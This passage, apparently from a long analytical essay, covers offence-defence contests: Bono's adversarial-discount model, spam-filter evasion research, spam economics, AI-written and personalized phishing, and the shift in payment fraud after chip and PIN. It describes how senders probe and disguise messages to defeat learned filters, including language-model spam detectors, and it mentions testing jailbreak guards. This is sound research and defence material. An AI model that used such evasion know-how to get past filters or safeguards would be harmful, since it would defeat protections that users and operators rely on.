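With better tools, the defender learns about many more holes but can't do anything about most of them. Automation might raise the limit of 20, and then the result depends on how fast the limit rises compared with the number of holes attackers find. (Cunningham treats forgery as another case again, because there the defender has to judge whether an item is genuine.)

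### Bono's adversarial discount

In the models so far, a better attack leaves the defence as good as it was. Real attackers also work on the defence itself, as when spammers rework a message to suit a particular filter. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models both effects. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

where q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side invests in AI, and d is the defender's investment. The signal strength s measures how much useful information the defender has about attacks. The other two terms depend on the attacker's investment, a. Amplification, h, starts at 1 and rises as the attacker's tools become more potent, whether or not there is any defence. The effectiveness of each unit of defence, δ, falls as the attacker learns to get round it. Bono calls the share of effectiveness lost in this way the adversarial discount.

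The formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach. These odds equal the baseline odds multiplied by h and divided by 1 + δds.

Suppose the baseline probability is 0.10, signal strength is 1, effectiveness starts at 1 and the defender invests 4 units. The defence reduces the risk from 10% to 2.2%. Then the attacker doubles h and cuts δ to 0.4.

| Situation | h | δ | d | Breach risk |
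|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker stands still | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.2% |
| Attacker only becomes more potent | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4.3% |
| Attacker only erodes the defence | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.1% |
| Attacker does both | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 7.9% |
| Defender then adjusts | 2 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 4.9% |
| Defender restores the old risk | 2 | 0.4 | 22.5 | 2.2% |

The fifth row uses Bono's solution for the defender's best response. It assumes that 4 units was the most economical investment at the start and that the attacker makes no further move. The defender then roughly doubles its investment and accepts a risk of 4.9%, because getting back to 2.2% would take more than five times the original investment and the extra safety wouldn't be worth the cost. In this example, a forecast that ignores the attacker's response underestimates the risk, and one that includes it but leaves out the defender's response overestimates the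 risk.

The defence is still worth having after the attacker adapts. Without it, the more potent attacker would succeed 18% of the time instead of 7.9%.

To compare the two sides, Bono defines an arms race ratio, R. It is the increase in breach risk from a little more attacking investment, divided by the decrease from a little more defence:

R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ

where h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change as the attacker invests. The first term comes from amplification and the second from erosion. Below 1, an extra unit does more for the defender, and above 1 it does more for the attacker. Both terms grow with d, so the defender's own investment raises the ratio. For example, suppose the attacker has not yet invested, and its first unit would raise h at a rate of 0.5 and lower δ at the same rate. With no defence in place R is 0.5, and with 4 units it is 4.5.

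A defender can be doing well even when the ratio is high. In this example, the breach risk falls from 10% to 2.2% as R rises from 0.5 to 4.5. A higher R means that the next unit of defence would achieve less and that the attacker has more to gain by investing. Bono suggests that this is how attackers came to use AI. When AI tools were expensive to adopt, they became worthwhile only once there was enough defence to erode. Now that adoption costs almost nothing, attackers use them however much defence there is.

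The contest has at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided that the attacker's investment has diminishing returns and doesn't erode the defence too quickly. The second condition can be stated in terms of 1/δ, the number of units of defence needed to do what one unit did originally. Each extra unit of attacking investment must raise 1/δ by no more than the previous unit did. Erosion of the form δ = 1/(1 + βa) just meets this condition. Exponential erosion breaks it, and there may then be several equilibria.

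If there is only one equilibrium and neither side overreacts, the contest settles there from any starting point. A defender who invests late ends up in the same position as one who invests early, but suffers more breaches on the way.

Bono's main result is that sharing signals across attack surfaces lowers the risk of a breach. A large organisation has many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and its analysts have limited time. If they divide their attention equally among ten surfaces and learn nothing from one that helps with another, the signal strength on each is 0.1. In the example with a passive attacker, the breach risk on each surface is then 7.4%. If everything they learn on one surface helps fully on all the others, the signal strength returns to 1 and the risk falls to 2.2%. With half as much sharing, the risk is 3.4%.

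Bono writes that full sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having many surfaces to choose from. This is true of the arms race ratio, which no longer depends on the number of surfaces, but an organisation with more surfaces is still more likely to suffer a breach. If breaches of the ten surfaces are independent, full sharing reduces the chance of at least one from 53% to 20%.

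Bono also argues that organisations spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing signals with each other. Protecting one company partly diverts attackers to others, while a company that shares what it knows bears the cost but gets only part of the benefit. This argument is plausible, but Bono bases it on economic analogy rather than a model with many defenders.

### Does technology change the balance?

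The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technology rarely moves the offence-defence balance much. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed defences. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no visible rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war as a share of the world's population swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend, although weapons changed radically.

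Tabarrok suggests that this is partly because attackers have to defend themselves too. A country that invades another must defend the territory it takes, and hackers need secure computers. Defenders also adapt. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing the ships. People who forecast disaster often extend only the attacker's trend and assume that everyone else will carry on as before.

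This is a fair criticism of anyone who stops at the 7.9% risk in Bono's example, before the defender replies. But the reply only lowers the risk to 4.9%, still above the original 2.2%, and it costs twice as much. Adaptation limits the damage but may not restore the old balance, and it helps even less when there is no cheap countermeasure.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Tabarrok in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), mainly with a future conflict between people and a hostile AI in mind. O'Keefe points out that war deaths don't measure the balance, because wars may be more frequent when attack is easy but longer and deadlier when defence is easy, as in the First World War. The size of states might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units could have held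 100,000 years ago.

A defender can also end up worse off if part of its work can't go faster, even when the rest speeds up as much as the attacker's. Suppose a defender needs 10 days to analyse a flaw and 20 to test the repair, while an attacker needs 40 days to exploit it. The repair is ready on day 30, before the attack. If AI makes the analysis and the attacker's work ten times faster but testing still takes 20 days, the attacker is ready on day 4 and the repair on day 21. Bono doubts that defenders can solve the problem by attacking their own systems, for the similar reason that they have to fix each flaw they find without breaking anything.

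Some changes also push a contest past a tipping point. Castles favoured defenders for centuries until cannon made their walls much less useful. When a contest has several equilibria, as Bono's model can if erosion is fast enough, a temporary shock may push it into a different one, where it may stay after the shock has passed. Forecasters could not foresee such a shift from a long record of stability.

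Finally, even a temporary advantage matters if it causes permanent losses. O'Keefe observes that a conquered people would take little comfort in knowing that their conqueror will later have to defend itself. On a smaller scale, users can put up with a few months of heavy spam and recover when the filters improve, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. A forecast of average risk over ten years would not distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones.

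### What researchers have measured

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions.

| Quantity | What is known |
|---|---|
| Number of flaws a search finds | Counted, as in Firefox |
| Total number of flaws | Unknown |
| Overlap between attackers' and defenders' finds | Studied before AI tools, without a firm answer |
| Form of the contest success function | Tested on sport, wars and laboratory games, where different forms fit about equally well |
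| Bono's amplification, erosion and signal sharing | Assumed |

Jia and colleagues explain why economists have estimated so few contest success functions. Researchers can rarely observe effort, so they use substitutes such as casualties or troop numbers. The outcome also affects the effort. In a study of professional basketball, Jia left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players, and games late in the season, when some teams have nothing left to play for. The same problem arises in security, where companies usually spend more on defence after a breach, so a simple comparison could make it look as if spending causes breaches. Even with good data, researchers may need an unrealistic number of contests to tell the main formulas apart.

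Bono's model has an extra difficulty because a and d measure how intensively each side uses AI, not how much it spends. Converting budgets into a and d requires knowing how much AI use each dollar buys.

Researchers could measure amplification and erosion separately by running a fixed attack and an adaptive one against the same system, with and without its defence. Amplification is any rise in the odds of success on the undefended system, and erosion is any further rise on the defended one. The tests of jailbreak guards described earlier cover the defended half of this comparison. Researchers have also begun to measure how attack success grows with computing power, which is relevant to amplification.

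## Spam filtering: how senders evade and outnumber filters

Spam filtering has the longest record of any contest in which adversaries adapt to improvements. Researchers have simulated the contest, tested old filters on newer mail, and measured how much spam people send. They have found that senders both rework their messages and send more of them.

### A sender who knows the filter

In 2004 most spam filters that learned from examples used a method called naive Bayes. The filter learns from sorted mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. If a word is eight times as common in spam, its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by eight. The filter treats every word as independent of the others, which is the naive part. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

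score(x) = log [P(spam)/P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|spam)/P(xᵢ|legitimate)]

where x is the message and xᵢ is one of its features, such as the presence of a particular word.

The filter blocks a message if its score is above a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues gave the filter one point for each correct decision and took one away for each spam message it missed. In their mildest setting, the filter lost 10 points for discarding a legitimate message, so it should block a message only if the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1. In their strictest setting, it lost 1,000 points, so the odds must exceed 500 to 1.

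They then added a sender who knows exactly how the filter works. The sender loses points for every alteration to a message and earns 20 points for every spam that gets through. The sender's best response is to find the alterations that bring the score below the threshold for the fewest points, and to make them if they total less than 20. For example, suppose the odds that a message is spam are 1,000 to 1, and each alteration loses the sender one point and divides the odds by four. Four alterations reduce the odds to about 4 to 1, which is low enough to get past the mildest filter.

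The defender's reply is a filter that expects these alterations. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which original spam messages the sender would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), over every x for which A(x) = x′

where A(x) is the sender's best response for message x. A message just below the old threshold now looks suspicious, because many disguised messages would end up there. A message that looks like obvious spam may now look more innocent, because a real spammer would have disguised it.

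Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. These are the numbers of spam messages that each filter missed in the mildest setting:

| What the sender can do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words, at a fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
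| Add words, at a cost per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught 80% of unaltered spam and none of the spam with added words. A filter designed to account for the alterations matched the ordinary filter's original performance in two cases and reached about four fifths of it in the third. It wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

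This recovery is partly due to the order of play, because the sender in these tests still believes that the filter is ordinary. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe Dalvi and colleagues as playing out the first two steps of a longer exchange of best responses. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue with added words, it never reached an equilibrium. The filter learned to discount the words that senders were adding, so senders dropped them. The filter then stopped discounting those words, which made them useful to senders again, and its performance swung back and forth between two levels.

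Newer filters can fail just as completely. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports on filters built from two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. After training, they correctly classified 98.8% to 99.7% of messages in two public collections, including Ling-Spam, but one kind of alteration left them unable to flag any spam.

### A sender who has to experiment

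Real senders rarely know exactly how a filter works. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead considered a sender who can only learn by experimenting. This sender opens an account behind the filter, sends test messages to that account and checks which ones arrive.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had sorted by hand. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a related method that also adds up a weight for each feature. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated sender knew only a list of ordinary English words. Lowd and Meek ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and each word list.

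| Words the sender knows | Filter | Median alterations needed | Median test messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half the time, the sender's disguise needed at most 17% more alterations than the best possible one, and it never needed more than 50% more. A sender who didn't know how the filter worked therefore mainly needed extra time and test messages. Even 261,000 messages is very little for an industry that was sending 61 billion a day in 2006, although a provider might notice one account receiving so many. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that a sender who knew something about spam filtering would need far fewer test messages.

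The search failed in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy because the sender never got the first clue it needed. The medians exclude these runs. The filters were also unusually strict, each blocking 10% of legitimate mail (some of which users had probably mislabelled), and they did not change during the search. Lowd and Meek asked whether what a sender learns about a filter would remain useful if the provider kept retraining it, but they did not test this.

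### How filters age

A filter that nobody retrains, by contrast, can lose accuracy quickly. In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) trained a separate filter on the spam of each year from 2000 to 2016 and tested each one on the other years. The spam came from Bruce Guenter's archive, collected since 1998 at addresses that exist only to attract spam. The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001 and then levelled off. Words such as "free" and "money" were among the strongest signs of spam in 2000 and 2001 but mattered much less later.

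Filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 stayed accurate across the whole period, so a filter's age alone does not explain the loss. The archive holds little spam from 2000, and a filter trained on few examples may generalise badly. A bigger problem is that the legitimate mail for every year came from the energy company Enron, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs that a message was legitimate. A filter that has partly learned to recognise Enron's mail will seem to stay accurate whatever spammers do. The study shows that a frozen filter can lose much of its accuracy, but not how fast a typical one does.

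Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, instead ran six releases of a real filter on 2.2 million messages from the same archive. The filter was SpamAssassin, which is free and made of hand-written rules. The rules introduced in each release matched spam less often in the years after it came out, except for those in the newest release, which was probably too recent for senders to have reacted. The January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release in over 65% of the spam from 2006, but in less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

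That drop is probably larger than the loss of protection. A filter can match fewer rules and still block a message, and the 2007 release was compared with one from 2009, whose programmers had already seen the spam of 2007. It is also hard to tell how much of the change was a response to the filter. Most disguises became rarer once a release could detect them, as they would if senders were reacting. But programmers write rules for disguises that are common at the time, and many of those would have declined anyway. One disguise became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect it in 2003 and declined only after 2008.

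Some features of spam hardly change. Calais Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan's analysis of 2,500 messages, which attributed 70% of the variation in SpamAssassin's results to a component that stayed constant over time and 16% to one that changed. Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam is a myth. A filter may therefore become less effective against the newest campaigns but still stop most other spam.

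Retraining restores accuracy because it teaches the filter what senders are doing now. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda simulated this with ten batches of mail. The sender knew the current filter and altered the next batch to evade it. Filters that retrained on all the altered messages so far did best. Filters that retrained only on unaltered spam got steadily worse at catching altered spam, even though they had more and more examples to learn from.

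But retraining always comes after the change it corrects. Li and Vorobeychik consider it a weak solution on its own, because senders evade a new filter quickly, while people have to label many messages before the provider can retrain it. Suppose a filter misses 2% of spam on the day of training and one percentage point more each week after that. It misses 4% on average if the provider retrains every four weeks, and 2.5% if the provider retrains weekly. If senders then adapt twice as fast, the average with weekly retraining rises to 3%. The filter catches 98% of spam on the day of training in every case, so a forecast also has to account for how fast senders adapt and how often the provider retrains.

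Researchers can easily miss this decay. They usually shuffle a collection of old mail, train on one part and test on the rest, so messages from the same campaign end up in both parts. *TESSERACT* (2024) describes this problem in malware detection. A random split is likely to put at least one example of every malware family in the training data, whereas a detector in use has to catch families that did not exist when its developers trained it. Testing on data from after the training period avoids the problem. By that standard, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda's most accurate filter had an unfair advantage because it was trained on a sample from all the years, and nobody filtering mail in 2000 could have trained on spam from 2016.

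Old test collections also make progress harder to measure. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino and colleagues, 2023) found that most filters published between 2018 and 2020 reported an accuracy above 90%, and one reached 99.89%. Researchers had developed and tested these filters on mail from about 2000 to 2010. A plot of the scores by year of publication would therefore show how well the best filters handled spam from a decade earlier.

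### Why better filters can mean more spam

Senders can also respond by sending more spam. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* explains why a better filter may encourage this. Spammers compete for readers' limited attention. When filters everywhere block most spam, a message that gets through faces less competition and is more likely to make a sale. That attracts more senders, since anyone can enter the business cheaply, and they keep coming until the average sender makes no profit. The article compares them to fishermen, who each gain from a larger catch but all suffer when the sea is depleted.

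This argument becomes clearer with a little algebra. Let f be the share of messages that get past the filter, D the number delivered, r(D) what each delivered message earns and c the cost of sending one. Senders enter until a message earns just what it costs:

f × r(D) = c

The number sent is then V = D/f, which equals D × r(D)/c, so total spending on spam equals the industry's total earnings. If inboxes are so full that extra spam lowers total earnings, a filter that lets less spam through raises those earnings, and spammers send more. If inboxes are already fairly clear, a better filter lowers both earnings and the number of messages sent.

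Suppose it costs $10 to send a million messages. Delivered messages earn almost $1,000 per million when inboxes contain hardly any spam, and that rate falls by $100 for every million delivered.

| Share caught | Delivered (millions) | Sent (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 95% | 8 | 160 |
| 98% | 5 | 250 |
| 98.75% | 2 | 160 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

Spam volume rises as filters improve, until they block 98% of spam, and then collapses. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* warns that no amount of spending on filters will be enough, but in this example that is true only until volume peaks. Delivered spam falls with each improvement in the table. If nothing else changes, senders in this model can't fully offset a better filter by sending more, because the extra messages are profitable only if inboxes contain less spam. For as much spam to arrive as before, sending must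 get cheaper, each delivered message must earn more, or senders must find a way around the filter.

The article is right that the rise in volume at the time fitted the theory, but senders were also getting access to cheap networks of hijacked computers, which would have increased volume even if filters had not improved. Separating the two effects would take data on senders' costs, which they do not publish.

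The article also recommends misleading the senders. Senders can test for free which of their messages filters divert, as the sender in Lowd and Meek's experiment did. If providers ran many fake accounts that behaved like real people, senders would waste messages on them and could no longer tell what their test results meant.

### Spam as an industry

In *The Economics of Spam*, Reiley and Rao (2012) trace how this business changed under pressure from filters. Networks of specialists replaced independent senders. Some specialists rented out botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that send most spam, and others hired workers abroad to get past security checks designed to stop machines. A few companies also came to handle much of the world's email, because fighting spam costs large providers less per user.

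Reiley and Rao estimated that spam cost businesses and consumers about $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million. They calculated that society lost $100 for every dollar of a spammer's profit, three times the ratio for car theft. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a commentary by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts the benefit to spammers at about $300 million.

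According to Digitopoly, the estimate of spam's cost has two parts. The first is the amount of spam that gets past filters multiplied by its cost to recipients. The second is spending on technology, including filters. Spam can therefore do a lot of harm even when very little of it arrives, because keeping it out costs money.

Defenders can also attack the business instead of the messages by narrowing the gap between its costs and revenue. Police and companies can shut down botnets, which makes sending more expensive, or press card payment processors to drop merchants who advertise by spam, which makes each delivered message worth less. In the example above, with a filter that catches 95%, doubling the cost of sending cuts the spam sent from 160 million messages to 120 million and the spam delivered from 8 million to 6 million. Halving what each message earns has the same effect. Unlike a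 better filter, these measures never increase the amount sent. A takedown works only until senders find or build another network, while a merchant who can't take card payments has to find a new bank.

### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Spam makes up a much smaller share of email than it once did. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put the share at 80–90% in the years before 2012, when it began to fall. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, measured 44.99% in 2025. There were once between four and nine spam messages for every legitimate one, and there is now fewer than one. The number of spam messages may have fallen less than this ratio, because the amount of legitimate email has also changed. Some senders may also have moved to other channels, as the Conversable Economist suggested in 2013.

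The more dangerous kinds of mail have not declined in the same way. Kaspersky's users encountered over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. APWG (2026) is an industry group that tracks phishing, which uses messages and websites to trick people into giving away passwords or money. It counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, up 10.1% from the first. June's total was the highest of any month since April 2023.

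Senders have also taken up AI. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They tested their methods for recognising machine-written text on mail from before ChatGPT's release, almost all of which people must have written. By April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain money. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), these emails are more formal and contain fewer mistakes, and senders seem to be using AI to compare wordings. The study covered only emails that Barracuda had caught, so it can't show whether AI helps spam get past filters.

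A high share of AI-written spam also does not imply more victims. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that the figure was not a worry as long as the spam remained text. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment with 7,700 people, supports this view for generic messages but not for personalized ones. Generic phishing emails written by AI attracted about as many clicks as those written by people. When the AI first searched the web for information about each recipient, almost three times as many people clicked, and personalizing the emails cost very little. If all phishing were personalized in this way, filters would have to let through only about a third as much to keep the number of clicks the same.

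Google has long advertised that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and Microsoft (2026) publishes quarterly comparisons of its filter with those of other vendors, based on threats found in real mail. Such figures are closer to actual use than a test on old mail, but a provider can count a missed message only if somebody later recognises it as malicious. Spam sent from hijacked accounts is also harder to filter, because blocking those accounts would block their owners' legitimate mail. According to figures from the security firm VIPRE, cited by TechRadar (2026), compromised accounts delivered 33% of commercial spam in early 2026.

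| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spam's share of email | 45% in 2025 | How much arrives and what damage it does |
| Phishing sites | 1.07 million in the second quarter of 2026 | How many people they deceive |
| Share of detected spam written by AI | At least 51% in April 2025 | Spam that escapes detection, and whether AI makes it more effective |
| Catch rate | Over 99.9%, according to Google | Volume, unrecognised spam and lost legitimate mail |

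None of these is a measure of harm. The number of spam messages delivered is closer to one, and the number of people who respond is closer still. Reiley and Rao's estimate measures harm in money, but it dates from 2012, when spam mostly advertised goods, and an update would need to give more weight to fraud.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2004

Much of this was foreseeable when Gates made his forecast. Fawcett had already described how the content and amount of spam changed and how senders disguised their messages. Later in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues wrote that "complete automation will never be possible" in keeping filters up to date. A careful forecaster could have predicted that filters would keep scoring well on old mail but need constant retraining in use, and that spam would continue as long as it was profitable.

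Gates's remedies were better than his forecast. Puzzles, computations and fees would all have raised the cost of sending each message, which in the model above reduces both the amount of spam sent and the amount delivered. The forecast failed because too few people adopted the remedies. A forecaster could have asked who would pay to introduce such a system before everyone else was using it.

The amount of spam was much harder to predict. Its share of email fell between 2004 and 2005. Extending that decline in a straight line gives 59% for 2006, but the actual share was above 90%. Extending the new trend would then have missed the fall to 45% by 2025. (The figures come from different companies, but that can't explain such large swings.) Even a forecaster who understood the economics would have needed to know whether inboxes were still crowded enough for better filters to attract more spam.

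The safest forecast in 2004 would have been that two years later most email would still be spam, but most people would see little of it as long as email companies kept spending on filters. No one could have predicted from what was known then that spam volume would double in 2006 or start to decline around 2012.

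## Payment fraud: how criminals move to weaker channels

Payment fraud is better documented than spam because banks count the losses in money. It also shows displacement more clearly. A thief who can no longer use a stolen card in shops can use its number online, use a cloned card abroad, or phone the owner and ask for a transfer.

### How a fraud detector works in use

When someone pays by card, the bank has a moment to decide whether to approve the payment. As *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* explains, the approval system authenticates the card, identifies the cardholder and checks the payment against limits set by the bank or the merchant. Modern systems also score each payment's fraud risk using features such as the amount, the merchant and the customer's past spending. The bank approves payments with low scores, blocks those with the highest, and refers a few others to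 its staff or asks the customer to confirm them. It usually learns of missed fraud from customer complaints, often weeks later.

Fraud is so rare that a detector's overall accuracy means little. It affects about 1 in 10,000 payments, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A system that approved everything would be right 99.99% of the time. A useful detector might stop 800 of the fraudulent payments but also about 10,000 legitimate ones (0.1%). Its accuracy would be lower, at 99.90%, and only 7% of the payments it stopped would be fraudulent.

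Late complaints make a detector look better than it is. If customers have reported only half of the 200 missed frauds by the end of the month, the bank knows of 800 caught and 100 missed, and calculates a catch rate of 89% instead of 80%. The error is largest just after criminals find a new method, because few victims have noticed yet. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, and many of the cases counted in 2025 therefore began earlier.

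When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Unless the customer objects, it may count a blocked legitimate purchase as prevented fraud. If it retrains the detector only on payments that went through, it also loses examples of the fraud it blocks best. The bank could estimate how often it is right by letting a random sample of suspicious payments through, but it would have to accept the losses from the fraudulent ones.

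UK Finance reports that banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Criminals stole the other £703 million. That figure counts confirmed losses, while the £1.68 billion depends on judgements about payments that never happened. If the card figures are roughly right, banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. Card losses fell by only 4% because criminals tried to steal a fifth more. If banks had stopped fraud at the 2016 rate, card losses in 2025 would have been £743 million instead of £595 million.

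### Chip and PIN in the UK

A bank gains less from protecting one channel when thieves can switch to another. Suppose a thief earns £100 an hour from copied cards and could earn £80 from online purchases with stolen card numbers. A perfect defence against copying reduces the thief's earnings by only £20 an hour, although a test of that defence would show that it stopped all card copying.

British cards used to rely on a signature and a magnetic stripe, which holds fixed data that thieves can easily copy. A chip produces new data for each payment, and a PIN makes a stolen card harder to use. The switch to chip and PIN gained pace in 2004 and was almost complete by August 2006 (King 2012, *Chip-and-PIN*). From July 2005, shops that had not upgraded bore the losses that chip and PIN would have prevented.

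The 2004 losses below come from The Register's *UK card fraud hits £505m* (2005) and the law firm Pinsent Masons. The 2010 losses come from King's two papers, the second of which is *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019). The rest come from UK Finance.

| Losses on UK cards (£ million, rounded) | 2004 | 2010 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 48 | 16 | 5 |
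| Lost or stolen cards | 114 | 44 | 95 | 110 |
| Remote purchases (online, telephone and mail order) | 151 | 226 | 506 | 424 |
| Other | 109 | 47 | 54 | 57 |
| Total | 504 | 365 | 671 | 595 |

Chip and PIN reduced card fraud in shops, as its designers intended. Electronic Payments International reported that losses at UK shops fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009. Card counterfeiting has almost disappeared, but losses on lost or stolen cards have returned nearly to their old level. Contactless payment, which usually needs no PIN, is probably one reason for the renewed losses. It accounted for £46.8 million of fraud in 2025.

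The clearest displacement was to countries that still used magnetic stripes. British chip cards kept their stripes for use abroad, so thieves could still copy them and use the copies wherever shops and cash machines read only the stripe. King found that counterfeit losses within the UK fell from £46 million in 2006 to £17 million in 2010, but that counterfeiting abroad rose enough in 2007 and 2008 to increase the overall total. As the rest of Europe adopted chips, the United States' share of foreign losses on UK cards grew from 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010. Counterfeit losses fell sharply again in 2016 and 2017, after American shops began to accept chips.

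The case for displacement to online shopping is weaker than it looks from the table. Remote purchase fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008, growing about 21% a year to reach £328.4 million, according to Electronic Payments International. But it had already grown by 24% in 2004, before most of the change to chip and PIN. APACS, the payments industry body, attributed the 2004 rise to the growth of remote selling, so much of the later increase might have happened without chip and PIN. French figures are better evidence of displacement, because King found that losses on remote purchases in France grew faster than the purchases themselves.

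Defenders could also protect the new channel. Total UK card losses fell from £610 million in 2008 to £365 million in 2010, partly because banks and shops adopted 3-D Secure, which asks online shoppers for extra proof of identity. But losses later rose to a new peak in 2018.

### Chip cards in the United States

The United States switched to chip cards a decade after Britain, so forecasters could learn from Britain's experience. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2013) predicted that counterfeiting would fall and that other fraud would probably rise. In October 2015, American shops without chip readers became liable for counterfeit fraud that a reader would have stopped.

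The first results fitted the forecast. King reported that fraud on in-person card payments fell from 12.2 basis points in 2015 to 9.3 in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, or $1 in every $10,000 spent.)

Longer records for debit card payments, however, show no surge in remote fraud after chips arrived, as Hayashi (2025) reported in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*. On the networks that handle most of these payments, including Visa and Mastercard, the remote fraud rate rose by more than two basis points in the two years before chips arrived and by less than two in the two years after. Hayashi (2025) found in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* that counterfeiting on these networks did not fall between 2015 and 2021 either. By 2023 it had dropped slightly, to 8.0 basis points, according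 to Hayashi (2026) in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*. The rate for all in-person fraud on these networks was 14.2 basis points that year, compared with 1.0 on Australian cards and 0.7 in the European Economic Area (EEA).

King's figures also include credit cards and cover only one year of change, so both sets of results can be right. Hayashi suggests that thieves had little reason to stop committing fraud in American shops. They could still copy the magnetic stripe, and a stolen card usually worked without a PIN. American companies had also already adopted tools against online fraud, which British companies mostly lacked in 2004.

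The 2013 forecast correctly assumed that criminals would respond, but it was based on a British defence that had closed the old channel much more tightly. To predict displacement, a forecaster needs to know how well the new defence will protect the old channel and how well the alternatives are already defended.

### From stolen cards to persuaded customers

Many banks now ask online shoppers for a one-time passcode, but UK Finance reports that criminals trick customers into revealing the codes. Criminals stole almost the same amount through remote purchases in 2025 as in 2016, but the number of cards affected rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million and the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. They made up for smaller thefts by committing more of them, much as spammers did.

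A criminal can also persuade customers to send the money themselves, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud. Identity checks do little to stop this because the real customer is making the payment. British losses from these scams rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell from £784 million to £703 million.

| Authorised scams in the UK | How they work | Losses in 2025 | Trend |
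|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments | The victim means to pay a real company or person, but a criminal supplies different account details | £139 million | From over half of scam losses in 2020 to under a quarter |
| Dishonest payees | The victim pays the intended person for an investment, goods or a supposed relationship that proves false | £437 million | Up 35% in a year |

Banks have better tools against redirected payments than against investment scams. They can check the payee's name against the account and warn the customer if the two don't match. In an investment scam the name may match, and victims who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. Victims also often begin with small payments that look normal.

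Losses moved towards the scams that banks find harder to stop, as expected from displacement. The loss figures don't show whether the same criminals changed methods or new ones arrived, and some of the 2025 increase comes from older scams that victims reported only that year.

The EEA has a similar pattern. EBA (2025), announcing a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, said that strong customer authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers is increasing. (Strong authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone.)

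### Losses as a share of spending

British card fraud has the longest detailed series. The 2004 rate comes from Professional Security, a trade magazine.

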